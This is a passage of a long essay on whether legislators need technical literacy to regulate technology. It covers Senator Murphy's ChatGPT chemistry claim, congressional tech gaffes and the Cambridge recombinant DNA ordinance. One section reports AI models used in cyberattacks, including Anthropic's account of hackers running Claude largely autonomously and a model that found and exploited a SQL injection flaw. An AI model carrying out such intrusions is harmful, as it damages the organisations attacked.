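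People who knew chemistry disagreed on the separate question of how good ChatGPT was at it. Some chemists who replied to Murphy called its grasp of the subject "superficial and often wrong," according to VICE. Bloom (2023), in *A Chemist Chats with ChatGPT. How Does it Do?*, tried it that same week and found that it did very well, with some notable exceptions, including a basic question. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, had been testing early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI since September 2022. He thought such models could transform the field, according to the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era* (2023). Someone who knows that a model predicts tokens still has to test it to find out how much chemistry it can do.

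Some of the people correcting Murphy made technical mistakes too. A note that Twitter users attached to his post called ChatGPT "a system of averages," which is a poor description of a neural network. The Daily Beast referred to GPT-3.4, a model that did not exist. VICE attributed ChatGPT's knowledge of chemistry to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, when most of that knowledge came from its training. These mistakes did little to weaken the critics' main point, that the chatbot had decided nothing, and Murphy likewise argued that his wording did little to weaken his own main point.

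Murphy's forecast is hard to score because "Something is coming" gives no date, harm or probability, so almost any later event would fit it. The part about chemistry looks more accurate now than the critics would have expected. By December 2025 the best models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex (2025), summarizing a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. On his warning that we aren't ready, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in September that Congress was unlikely to act on AI before the midterm elections, with a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs the only plausible exception. The disaster that Murphy thought possible has not happened, and better chemistry scores do not show that it will.

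### What a wrong description can do to a law

The critics' stronger argument, beyond vocabulary, was that how legislators understand a chatbot can affect which laws they consider. A legislator who thinks a chatbot decided to learn chemistry may look for ways to restrain a machine with a will of its own. If he understands that a company chose the training text and released the product, he may instead consider making companies disclose their training data, having someone test models for dangerous knowledge before release, or making developers liable for what the models produce. Grady Booch, a software engineer who told Murphy to inform himself better, also said that OpenAI was behaving unethically by not disclosing where its training text came from.

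Venkatasubramanian gave examples of what he thought Congress was neglecting. He said the government was auditing Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white taxpayers because of an automated decision system that no one would think was sentient. He also wanted strict rules for any system that answers a suicide hotline, whether or not it is ChatGPT. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, worried that hype was drawing attention away from AI's dependence on a handful of companies.

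These replies combined a technical correction with a view about priorities. Mitchell drew on expertise that Murphy lacked when she said that ChatGPT decides nothing. Venkatasubramanian's claim that Congress should deal with present harms before hypothetical ones was a judgment about likelihood and values, so a senator could fully accept the technical correction and still give more weight to future harms.

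Not all the critics concluded that Congress should stop listening to Murphy. Venkatasubramanian suspected an organized campaign of fear-mongering, though he could not say who was behind it. He thought Murphy himself was "genuinely concerned." Meredith Broussard, who studies technology at New York University, told Gizmodo that the senator was "learning in public" and that there was nothing wrong with making mistakes along the way.

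### Where the claim came from

The Daily Beast, citing a single unnamed source, reported that Murphy got the claim from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology. The transcript of their talk "The AI Dilemma" makes this plausible. Harris and Raskin told their audience that models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" and that companies had already put this ability in the hands of more than 100 million people, and both ideas appear in Murphy's post.

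The word "decided" does not come from that passage. Harris had said earlier in the talk that he and Raskin were not claiming that the models were agentic or had goals of their own. Raskin had also correctly explained that developers train these models by removing words from text and having the model predict them. If Murphy's claim did come from the talk, this accurate account of the mechanism was lost in the retelling.

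Murphy's post also left out the harm. Harris had said that someone could ask ChatGPT how to make nerve gas with supplies from a hardware store, an alarming claim that chemists can check by asking the model and judging whether its instructions would work. Murphy described only a machine that had mysteriously gained a new ability. A staffer with a little interactional expertise might have told him to cut the word "decided" and keep the nerve gas, which would have made the warning harder to dismiss and easier to test.

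### A cyberattack and a charge of regulatory capture

In November 2025 a famous AI researcher rebuked Murphy again, this time for believing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in September to attack 30 organizations, including government agencies in several countries. It described this as the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. Murphy wrote the same week, according to Common Dreams, that AI would destroy us sooner than we think unless Congress immediately made regulating it a priority.

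Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* summarizes his argument that companies such as Anthropic use questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would shut out open models, whose weights anyone can download. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to achieve regulatory capture.

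LeCun's objection was about Anthropic's interests. The company keeps its weights private and would gain if Congress restricted competitors that publish theirs. But LeCun worked for Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models and would lose from the same rules. Both sides were technically literate and had something at stake, so Murphy could not have used technical literacy to decide which to believe. He was also unlikely to be duped, since five months earlier he had written that the companies' talk of ethical AI was "just whitewash."

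Evidence from people outside that rivalry began to arrive within a year. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that security teams had built to test their own defenses. Some victims suffered outages and others had their systems compromised. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike said it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI make decisions for them. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the hacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within ninety minutes, the model had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, an old type of weakness that lets an outsider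 run commands on a website's database.

CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so its account deserves some skepticism. The NCSC has less reason to exaggerate, and its view was mixed. The weaknesses attackers were exploiting were not new, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability but were still "an uplift" because they worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier.

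The NCSC sounded more worried a week later, when discussing the newest models rather than the tools criminals already had. Two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw, and the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability," according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In an earlier round of AISI tests, one model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts.

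LeCun's suggestion that the danger rested on questionable studies therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2025. Murphy's claim that AI would soon destroy us looks weak too, since organizations could have stopped nearly all the attacks by fixing known flaws. The charge of regulatory capture still stands, because a company can give an accurate warning and also hope to profit from it. The attackers' use of open models even gives Anthropic a better argument for restricting its competitors, although the hackers in Anthropic's own report used Claude, a closed model.

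Two other senators tried to check Anthropic's report. In December 2025, Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they asked what his office had learned from Anthropic, whether the hackers had attacked targets in the United States, and whether the White House knew of similar incidents. The senators didn't need to know how Claude works to ask these questions, and the answers would have been useful whether or not Anthropic was exaggerating.

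### What Murphy did next

Murphy kept speaking out about AI after the corrections. In June 2025, two years after the chemistry post, he published an essay calling it a "fraud" to say that regulation would make America lose its race with China, according to Axios (2025). He accused companies of hurrying to release "job-killing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). He had also spent time with AI executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to *TIME100 AI 2025* (Perrigo, 2025), a profile for the magazine's list of influential people in AI.

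Murphy also said in a speech in Paris that AI would probably be bigger than the printing press or the internet, according to his office. At a Senate hearing on education, he spoke as a parent about children who outsource critical thinking and friendship to AI. He cosponsored the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill to protect children from chatbots. In 2026, he joined Senator Brian Schatz in introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal an executive order Trump issued to discourage states from regulating AI.

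Most of these later warnings concern jobs, children, company profits and the powers of the states. They depend much less than the chemistry post did on how a model works. Murphy may have learned from the correction to avoid describing mechanisms, or he may have moved to subjects that matter more to voters. He told Perrigo that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be "good politics" for whichever party did it, and Axios noted that he might run for president in 2028. AI also became far more capable and widely used over those years, which would have given any senator more reason to talk about it.

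Nobody knows what Murphy would have done if the researchers had not corrected his post, so his record cannot be used to judge how the correction affected him, let alone how one would affect others. Murphy was an established senator with more than a million followers, and he answered his critics the same day. A first-term member, or an aide drafting a post for a cautious boss, might have reacted differently. If ridicule had discouraged a legislator from speaking, there would be little evidence of it, because nobody records the speeches that members decide not to give. People who look only at the lawmakers still talking about AI will therefore tend to conclude that ridicule is harmless.

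To estimate the effect, researchers would need to study many legislators, including some whom experts had corrected and others who had made similar mistakes that nobody noticed. They would then compare how much each group did about AI before and after the mistakes.

### Tubes, ads and Wi-Fi

Long before Murphy's post, people cited remarks in congressional hearings as proof that Congress does not understand technology. In June 2006 Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, who chaired the Commerce Committee, spoke against an amendment on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. He said the internet was "not a big truck" but "a series of tubes." He complained that "an Internet" his staff had sent him on a Friday arrived days later because commercial traffic had clogged the network.

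Stevens's description of the Internet as tubes was more defensible than his explanation of the late email. Engineers talk about the width of a pipe, and heavy traffic on a shared link does slow everyone down. But congestion usually delays a message by seconds at most, and a delay of days suggests a fault in a mail server. Stevens was using the email as evidence that heavy commercial users were crowding out everyone else, so this error weakened his argument in a way that calling an email "an Internet" did not.

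The committee split 11 to 11, which defeated the amendment. It approved the larger telecommunications bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. Congress left net neutrality to the Federal Communications Commission, which adopted rules, repealed them and adopted them again as control of the White House changed. A federal appeals court struck down the latest version in January 2025.

The best-known example came on April 10, 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah asked him how he could "sustain a business model in which users don't pay" for the service. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Many people took the question as a sign that Hatch did not know how Facebook made money.

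In the blog post *Once Again*, Fish argues that the question was rhetorical. The post's transcript, made from C-SPAN's video, supports this. Before asking the question, Hatch mocked people who claimed to be shocked that Facebook and Google share user data with advertisers. He asked whether they ever wondered why the sites were free, and said that anyone who doesn't pay in money will pay "in some other way." Someone who said this very likely knew about the ads. "Rhetorical" may not be quite the right word, though, since Hatch waited for the answer and said "I see. That's great." He seems to have wanted Zuckerberg to state the bargain out loud. Hatch then warned that Congress might over-regulate.

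Other members did get things wrong that week. Senator Brian Schatz said "email" when asking about WhatsApp, a messaging service, according to Pressman's *Make No Mistake, Mark Zuckerberg's Appearance Fanned the Flames* (2018). CJR's *'Next time you visit, please bring fiber'* (2018) recounted that a senator and a representative each asked whether Facebook secretly switched on phone microphones. But Pressman thought the slips obscured a lot of tough questioning, for example about advertisers who had used Facebook's filters to keep people of color from seeing housing ads. No senator defended the company, and members of both parties spoke in favor of tighter privacy rules.

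Senators introduced privacy bills that month, but none became law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act got further in 2022, when a House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Its sponsors and opponents disagreed over whether it should override state laws and how broad people's right to sue should be. California passed a privacy law in 2018, and the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

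In March 2023, three days before Murphy's chemistry post, Representative Richard Hudson of North Carolina asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, whether the app could "access the home Wi-Fi network." Chew, who looked puzzled, said it would have to use the network to reach the internet. A clip of the exchange spread widely, and VICE joked that politicians had considered banning TikTok because it uses Wi-Fi. The joke was less accurate about the hearing than Hudson was about the app, since the committee was mainly concerned with the app's Chinese owner and its users' data.

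Hudson then asked whether TikTok could reach other devices on the same network. The question was reasonable, because apps can look for other devices on a home network. Since 2020, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask for permission first. Chew said he believed the answer was no but that he would check.

Congress did pass a law this time, requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Hudson's committee approved the bill 50 to 0 in March 2024, and President Biden signed a version of it in April. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly delayed its enforcement. The law addressed the app's ownership but set no general limits on what apps may do on a home network, the subject of Hudson's question.

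These episodes do not fit Murphy's theory that people ridicule lawmakers to keep them from regulating. Stevens opposed a rule and Hatch warned against over-regulation, yet both were ridiculed as much as Murphy and Hudson, who wanted action. People mostly mocked how each man talked, whereas engineers who corrected lawmakers on the Stop Online Piracy Act objected to what the bill would do.

### Ignorance or lack of will

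After the Zuckerberg hearing, technology reporters argued that politicians could not deal with Facebook if they didn't understand the internet. The Intercept's *The Senate Is Afraid to Govern. That's Great News for Facebook* (2018) replied that the senators knew enough but did not want to govern. Its main example was Senator Lindsey Graham, who until recently had used a flip phone. Graham told Zuckerberg that someone who dislikes a Ford can buy a Chevy, and asked what equivalent an unhappy Facebook user could sign up for. Zuckerberg had no good answer. The article also pointed out that Congress had regulated the stock market and created Medicare without knowing every detail of finance or health insurance.

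The article found plenty of reluctance to regulate. Senator Bill Nelson treated legislation as a fallback, telling Zuckerberg that Congress would have to fix Facebook's privacy violations if the company didn't. Senator Dan Sullivan worried that Facebook's lobbyists would turn any regulation to its advantage. Facebook's shares rose by nearly 5 percent that day. The Intercept also blamed campaign money, noting that members of the two committees had received $604,000 from Facebook over a decade. That is weak evidence, because the committees included nearly half the Senate and the sum averages only about $1,300 per senator per year.

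The bills' outcomes mostly support The Intercept. The committee mocked for its Wi-Fi question produced a law in 13 months because both parties distrusted China. Privacy legislation failed despite years of hearings. Senator Maria Cantwell, a former technology executive, was among those who withheld support from the 2022 bill, because she thought its enforcement was too weak. In 2023, Anna Lenhart, a former House staffer, said Congress had been talking about AI's harms "forever," according to George Washington University's *What Washington should be doing to tackle AI risks* (2023). She was commenting on a series of meetings Senator Chuck Schumer was holding as a crash course for his colleagues.

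But three famous hearings make a poor sample, since people remember them for the gaffes, and a bill that passes isn't necessarily a good one. Members' ignorance did help Zuckerberg in at least one respect. According to CJR, he told them that AI would find and remove illegal and misleading posts, and nobody challenged him. A member who knew how often such systems failed could have asked for error rates. The Intercept named Cantwell as one of the few senators who made Zuckerberg uncomfortable, and her experience seems to have helped.

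Technical knowledge can also affect a legislator's willingness to act. Suppose a company tells a senator that a privacy rule would make its service impossible to run. A senator who cannot judge whether this is true risks being blamed, after voting for the rule, for breaking something that millions of constituents use. Doing nothing is safer, and a reporter will see it as a lack of courage. A senator has less to fear if a trusted adviser can say that the company is bluffing.

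## Recombinant DNA: scientists, Congress and a citizens' panel

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts a piece of DNA from one organism and joins it to DNA from another, often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry. A bacterium that takes up the combined DNA copies it each time it divides, so a flask of bacteria can soon hold billions of copies of a gene from a toad, a fly or a virus.

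Researchers usually used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In the early 1970s nobody could rule out that an altered strain would leave the laboratory inside a worker and spread a toxin, antibiotic resistance, or genes from a tumor-causing virus. Specialists raised this warning, and city councilors and a panel of residents later judged it. Both groups' judgments can now be checked against fifty years of evidence.

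### Scientists raise the alarm

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and to put the result into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard of the plan and telephoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later controversy, so his history is partly an insider's account.

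The technique soon became much easier. In June 1973 researchers at a conference on nucleic acids learned that two colleagues had joined plasmids carrying resistance to two different antibiotics. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and voted to publish the request. Berg led the resulting committee. In July 1974 its members asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: inserting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacterial strains that lacked them, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

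This part of the story favors deferring to the technically literate. Hardly anyone outside molecular biology knew that such experiments were possible, so laypeople could not have given the warning. The scientists also acted against their own interests in giving it, since they were calling for a halt to their own promising work.

In February 1975 they met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to start again. The organizers invited people doing or considering such research, people chosen by the session chairs, and experts on the hazards. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. A few lawyers spoke about liability and regulation. Science for the People, a left-wing group whose members included molecular biologists,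 sent an open letter saying that scientists should not make such decisions without the public. According to Fredrickson, the conference never formally discussed the letter.

The meeting also lacked some relevant expertise. Most molecular biologists had little training in infectious disease. When one working group proposed detailed safety rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. A French participant later regretted the absence of ecologists. The scientists at the meeting understood recombinant DNA well, but the danger depended partly on how bacteria behave in guts and sewers, which other people knew better.

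The organizers limited the debate to accidental hazards, according to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute. They left out the questions of whether people should alter living things at all and who would profit. On the last morning the participants agreed that most research could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had helped launch the pause.

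### Whom the federal guidelines bound

The NIH issued guidelines on June 23, 1976, that ranked experiments by estimated hazard and prescribed physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, the least strict, to P4. A P3 laboratory restricted entry and kept its air pressure low so that air flowed inward, while a P4 laboratory added airlocks, showers and waste treatment. Biological containment meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, such as the weakened *E. coli* strains classed as EK2.

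The estimates behind this ranking were educated guesses. The NIH official Bernard Talbot wrote that the risks "remain hypothetical" (Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). Biomedical researchers made up most of the committee that drafted the rules. The rules bound only NIH-funded research, so a university that broke them could lose its grants, but a company using its own money could ignore them.

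### "Refrain from using the alphabet"

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the crowded city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it placed a notice in the classified pages of a local newspaper announcing a public meeting about the construction. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and scientists who shared their worry invited a city councilor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the university's internal debate. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard" then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with the university for years.

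Vellucci called a hearing for June 23, the day the NIH guidelines came out. He asked the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet," presumably meaning abbreviations such as DNA and P3, because most people in the room, himself included, were laypeople who did not understand it. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) preserves the recording, in which he asked them to spell everything out "because we are here to listen." He expected the experts to explain their terms, whereas the researchers who corrected Senator Murphy in 2023 expected the politician to get those terms right.

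Much of what Vellucci believed about the research was wrong. He warned that it might produce "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." He demanded a guarantee of zero risk, which no scientist could honestly give for any experiment. But he also asked whether everyone in the room had *E. coli* inside them. They did, which was the main reason the choice of bacterium mattered.

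Other councilors found questions they could judge without biology. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist whose research was at stake, testified that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councilor David Clem asked what he would do if one did. Ptashne answered that this was extremely unlikely, and Clem replied that this did not answer his question. Clem later said he had soon realized he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked instead at how the scientists had written the rules. He asked Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organize Asilomar, whether she believed in civilian control of the military. His point was that people with a vested interest in an activity should not regulate it.

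A test of technical literacy would not have shown the council whom to believe, because Ptashne, Singer and the opponents of the work would all have passed it. Jonathan King, an MIT molecular biologist, testified that people got sick in his department's laboratories. The Nobel laureate George Wald and the biologist Ruth Hubbard, both of Harvard, also opposed the work. Vellucci reasoned that if Nobel laureates disagreed, a layman had to decide, and that he would side with the objectors. That rule was cautious, but it gave him no way to tell whether the objectors were right.

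He proposed banning all recombinant DNA work in the city for two years. Ptashne replied that this would halt almost every experiment in his department, including many that nobody had called dangerous. At a second hearing on July 7, the council instead voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium only on work that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The group complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides, and that experiments in less secure laboratories could continue.

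The council later extended the moratorium twice, so it lasted seven months. It had little effect on the universities, because Harvard's laboratory was still under construction and MIT's was not ready until late December.

### How the panel worked

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the council, he explained that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, who had a personal interest in the research, and he thought it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones without "preconceived views on the subject." He instead picked residents "from different walks of life" who he thought could be unbiased (Sullivan, 1976).

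Accounts of the panel's size differ. Sullivan's letter names nine people, with the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, as chair. By January 1977 the vice-chair, a businessman and former mayor named Daniel Hayes, was leading the panel, and Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, counted eight members. Time's *Doomsday* also gives eight. Comunale probably dropped out, since the panel was meant to advise his office and the city had an acting commissioner by then. Distillations and a 2026 anniversary article in Cambridge Day both give seven, but neither lists the members.

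The members knew more, and were perhaps less neutral, than the phrase "citizens' panel" suggests. None did biological research, but one was a physician certified in infectious diseases, experience that some of the working group at Asilomar lacked. Others included a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. Sheldon Krimsky, who studied public policy at Tufts University, was sympathetic to Science for the People, according to Scheffler. Sullivan chose all the members himself, so they were not a random sample of the city.

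Sullivan asked them only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. He let them hire consultants, see laboratory plans, request reports from the universities' safety committees and take questions from residents. They met twice a week for about four months. *From Controversy to Cure* recounts that the biologist Phillip Sharp received them at MIT and explained what its researchers planned to do. They modeled themselves on a jury and heard arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they listened to 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

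In their report, the citizens' panel members left aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside their task. They also claimed an advantage over scientists because they never worried about universities losing grants or researchers if the city banned the work.

### What the panel added

The panel unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. On February 7, 1977, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then adopted the recommendations 9 to 0. Vellucci voted in favor but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went beyond the federal rules in several ways:

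- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and at least one outside resident whom the city approved.
- Experiments in P3 laboratories had to use bacteria at least as weak as an EK2 strain.
- Researchers had to check the purity of their bacteria and test the altered ones for resistance to common antibiotics.
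- Institutions had to try to detect bacteria surviving in workers' intestines, and had to report unusual illnesses to the city.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories.

The ordinance banned experiments that needed stricter containment than this. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratory. Most importantly, the rules covered all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, whoever paid for it.

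Hayes said that the panel's extra safeguards came from other groups' studies, and that the EK2 rule came from one at the University of Michigan. The panel included that rule because the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3 laboratories. Hayes thought it would add caution "at not much trouble to the researcher." This reasoning was sensible and shows that the members understood how the two kinds of containment worked together.

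Two scientists who had disagreed about the research praised the panel. Wald, who still opposed the research, said the panel had done a "highly successful job educating itself" and had shown sober judgment. Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the EK2 rule was stricter than P3 work needed. Their agreement is better evidence than praise from one side. But both men were judging how the panel had worked and reasoned, and neither could yet know whether its answer was right.

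Others were less pleased once they had to work under the rules. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained to his provost that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Walter Gilbert of Harvard did some of his most important gene cloning at a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Why Congress passed nothing

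At the national level, companies remained free to ignore the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy asked Fredrickson at a hearing whether that was ominous. Fredrickson thought industry's precautions were probably just as strict, but admitted he did not know. The Carter administration asked for strict federal controls, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September. Congress considered others until 1980, each weaker than the last, but passed none.

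Distillations calls scientists' lobbying "a huge factor." Scientists who had done the first experiments and organized Asilomar testified at hearing after hearing. Watson campaigned against any legislation and regretted his early support for the pause, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Members of Congress also disagreed about how far regulation should go. News that engineered bacteria might soon make human insulin showed voters a benefit they could understand. King, who wanted controls, remembered blurting out in testimony that the research was "sacrilegious" and realizing at once that he had undermined his own analysis.

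The lobbyists also had new evidence. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut infection. Scientists had bred weaker strains, and they ran some of the feared experiments in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, with reassuring results. A senator who changed his mind in 1977 may have been responding to the evidence, the lobbying or both.

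In Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, critics pointed out that researchers' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly, so their risks and benefits could differ from other people's. According to King, some researchers were also filing patents and looking for investors while they talked publicly about freedom of research. These interests gave Congress a reason to have people outside the field check the evidence about *E. coli*, as Cambridge had done with the NIH guidelines.

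### Judging the ordinance

If the premise of the Cambridge ordinance was that nobody yet knew how dangerous the research was, it was true. The stronger belief, that the research might well start an epidemic, now looks mistaken. The NIH began relaxing its rules substantially at the end of 1978. By the time Harvard's P3 laboratory was ready, the work no longer required one, so the university never used it for recombinant DNA and turned it into offices. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA anywhere since the rules were relaxed. Safety rules might explain the clean record in the first few years, but they explain the later decades less well, because far more people have done such work under looser rules.

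Cambridge faced a small test in 1982, when a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen accidentally poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, and its president ended up taking water samples from sewers.

The rules suited the risk of accidents quite well, since they dealt with training, weak strains and sick workers, but they did nothing about deliberate misuse. The geneticist George Church, who was doing recombinant DNA research as Gilbert's student, told The Harvard Crimson that people in the debate had "completely ignored" bioterrorism. He thought the fear was overblown in one way and too small in another. At Asilomar, the scientists had confined the argument to accidents, and the citizens accepted that limit.

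The city did better than the NIH or Congress in the coverage of its rules, but it had written them for research, and they did not suit a factory with tanks of bacteria. In 1981 the council voted 8 to 1, with Vellucci against, to extend them to large-scale commercial work (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). It had acted in time in 1977, before Harvard's laboratory opened and about six weeks after MIT's was ready.

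The ordinance's legal record is mixed. Nobody overturned it, and in the 1980s the state's highest court upheld a different Cambridge health rule on grounds that strengthened the city's power over research. But the council accidentally repealed the DNA ordinance itself in 1978. Scheffler found that the repeal was noticed only when Biogen asked about moving to the city in 1980. By then the biohazards committee had also lost too many members to function. The city restored both, and its code still requires "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines, according to the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022).

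Some people also judge the ordinance by the industry that followed. Cambridge is now a world center of biotechnology, and 130 companies hold permits for biological research there. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict rules unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment. Biogen's internal documents support this argument. An executive preferred Cambridge because "the battle" had already "been fought" there, while neighboring towns were unpredictable. The Genetics Institute, which Ptashne founded, met angry residents in Somerville and Boston before it settled in Cambridge. But both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the industry grew quickly in California under looser rules. The boom shows that companies could operate under the ordinance, but not whether the bacteria were dangerous, because a company can prosper under rules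 against a hazard that doesn't exist.

The panel's record is good evidence that laypeople can weigh a technical dispute when they have months to study it, can question both sides and have a doctor among them. It gives little reason to trust the first person who raises an alarm, though. Vellucci was right that the city deserved a say, but a council that acted on his fears would have stopped harmless research for two years. The panel's recommendations were close to the experts' own guidelines, so a skeptic could say that it mostly deferred to them, only more slowly. But it also made additions, especially the coverage of private work, which the experts' guidelines lacked. This is also a single case, and people may remember it because it turned out well.

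### When the public and the experts diverged

Britain ran a much larger exercise in 2003, and the public's views did not end up close to the experts'. The government had to decide whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It commissioned a scientific review led by its chief scientific adviser, David King, a separate study of costs and benefits, and a national debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent board ran that summer.

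Anyone could take part in the debate. The organizers held six large regional meetings, local groups and councils held several hundred more, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. Because such a debate attracts people who already care about the issue, the board also recruited 77 people who had not been active on it. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks learning more about it, and then met again.

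More than half of those who returned questionnaires said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The small groups started out less hostile. As they learned more, they accepted that GM crops might bring some benefits, for example to poor countries, but they also became more worried about the risks. The scientific review concluded that the GM crops then on the market posed a very low risk to human health. Its conclusions about wildlife were less certain, and it recommended judging each crop separately.

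The open meetings exaggerated public opposition to GM food. *A Deliberative Future?* (2004), an evaluation of the debate by Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues, drew on a national survey in which 36 percent of people opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and most of the rest were undecided. But the recruited groups also became more worried, which self-selection cannot explain.

Part of the gap arose because the scientists asked whether the crops were likely to do harm, while many members of the public also asked who would profit, whether anyone needed the crops, and whether they could believe a government that had wrongly reassured them about "mad cow" disease. Better knowledge of genetics would not have answered those additional questions. The Cambridge panel had a much narrower question, about a hundred hours to work on it, and the power to demand documents. It was also considering laboratory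 research rather than food. Any of these differences might explain why it moved toward the experts.

Field trial results published that October supported the advice to judge each crop separately. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields because of the weedkillers farmers used with them, while GM maize fields had more. In March 2004 the government refused the beet and the rape and approved one variety of maize, with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers therefore planted none of the three. Most people who filled in the questionnaires had wanted this outcome, but the government did not give their answers as its reason.

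## Internet law: when engineers were heeded and when industry was trusted

The Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research had four months to study one question and no research or investments of their own at stake. American officials wrote the first rules for the internet faster, while being lobbied by companies with a great deal at stake. Technically literate people argued on both sides of most of these rules, so officials had to decide whom to believe on which questions.

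### The Clipper chip

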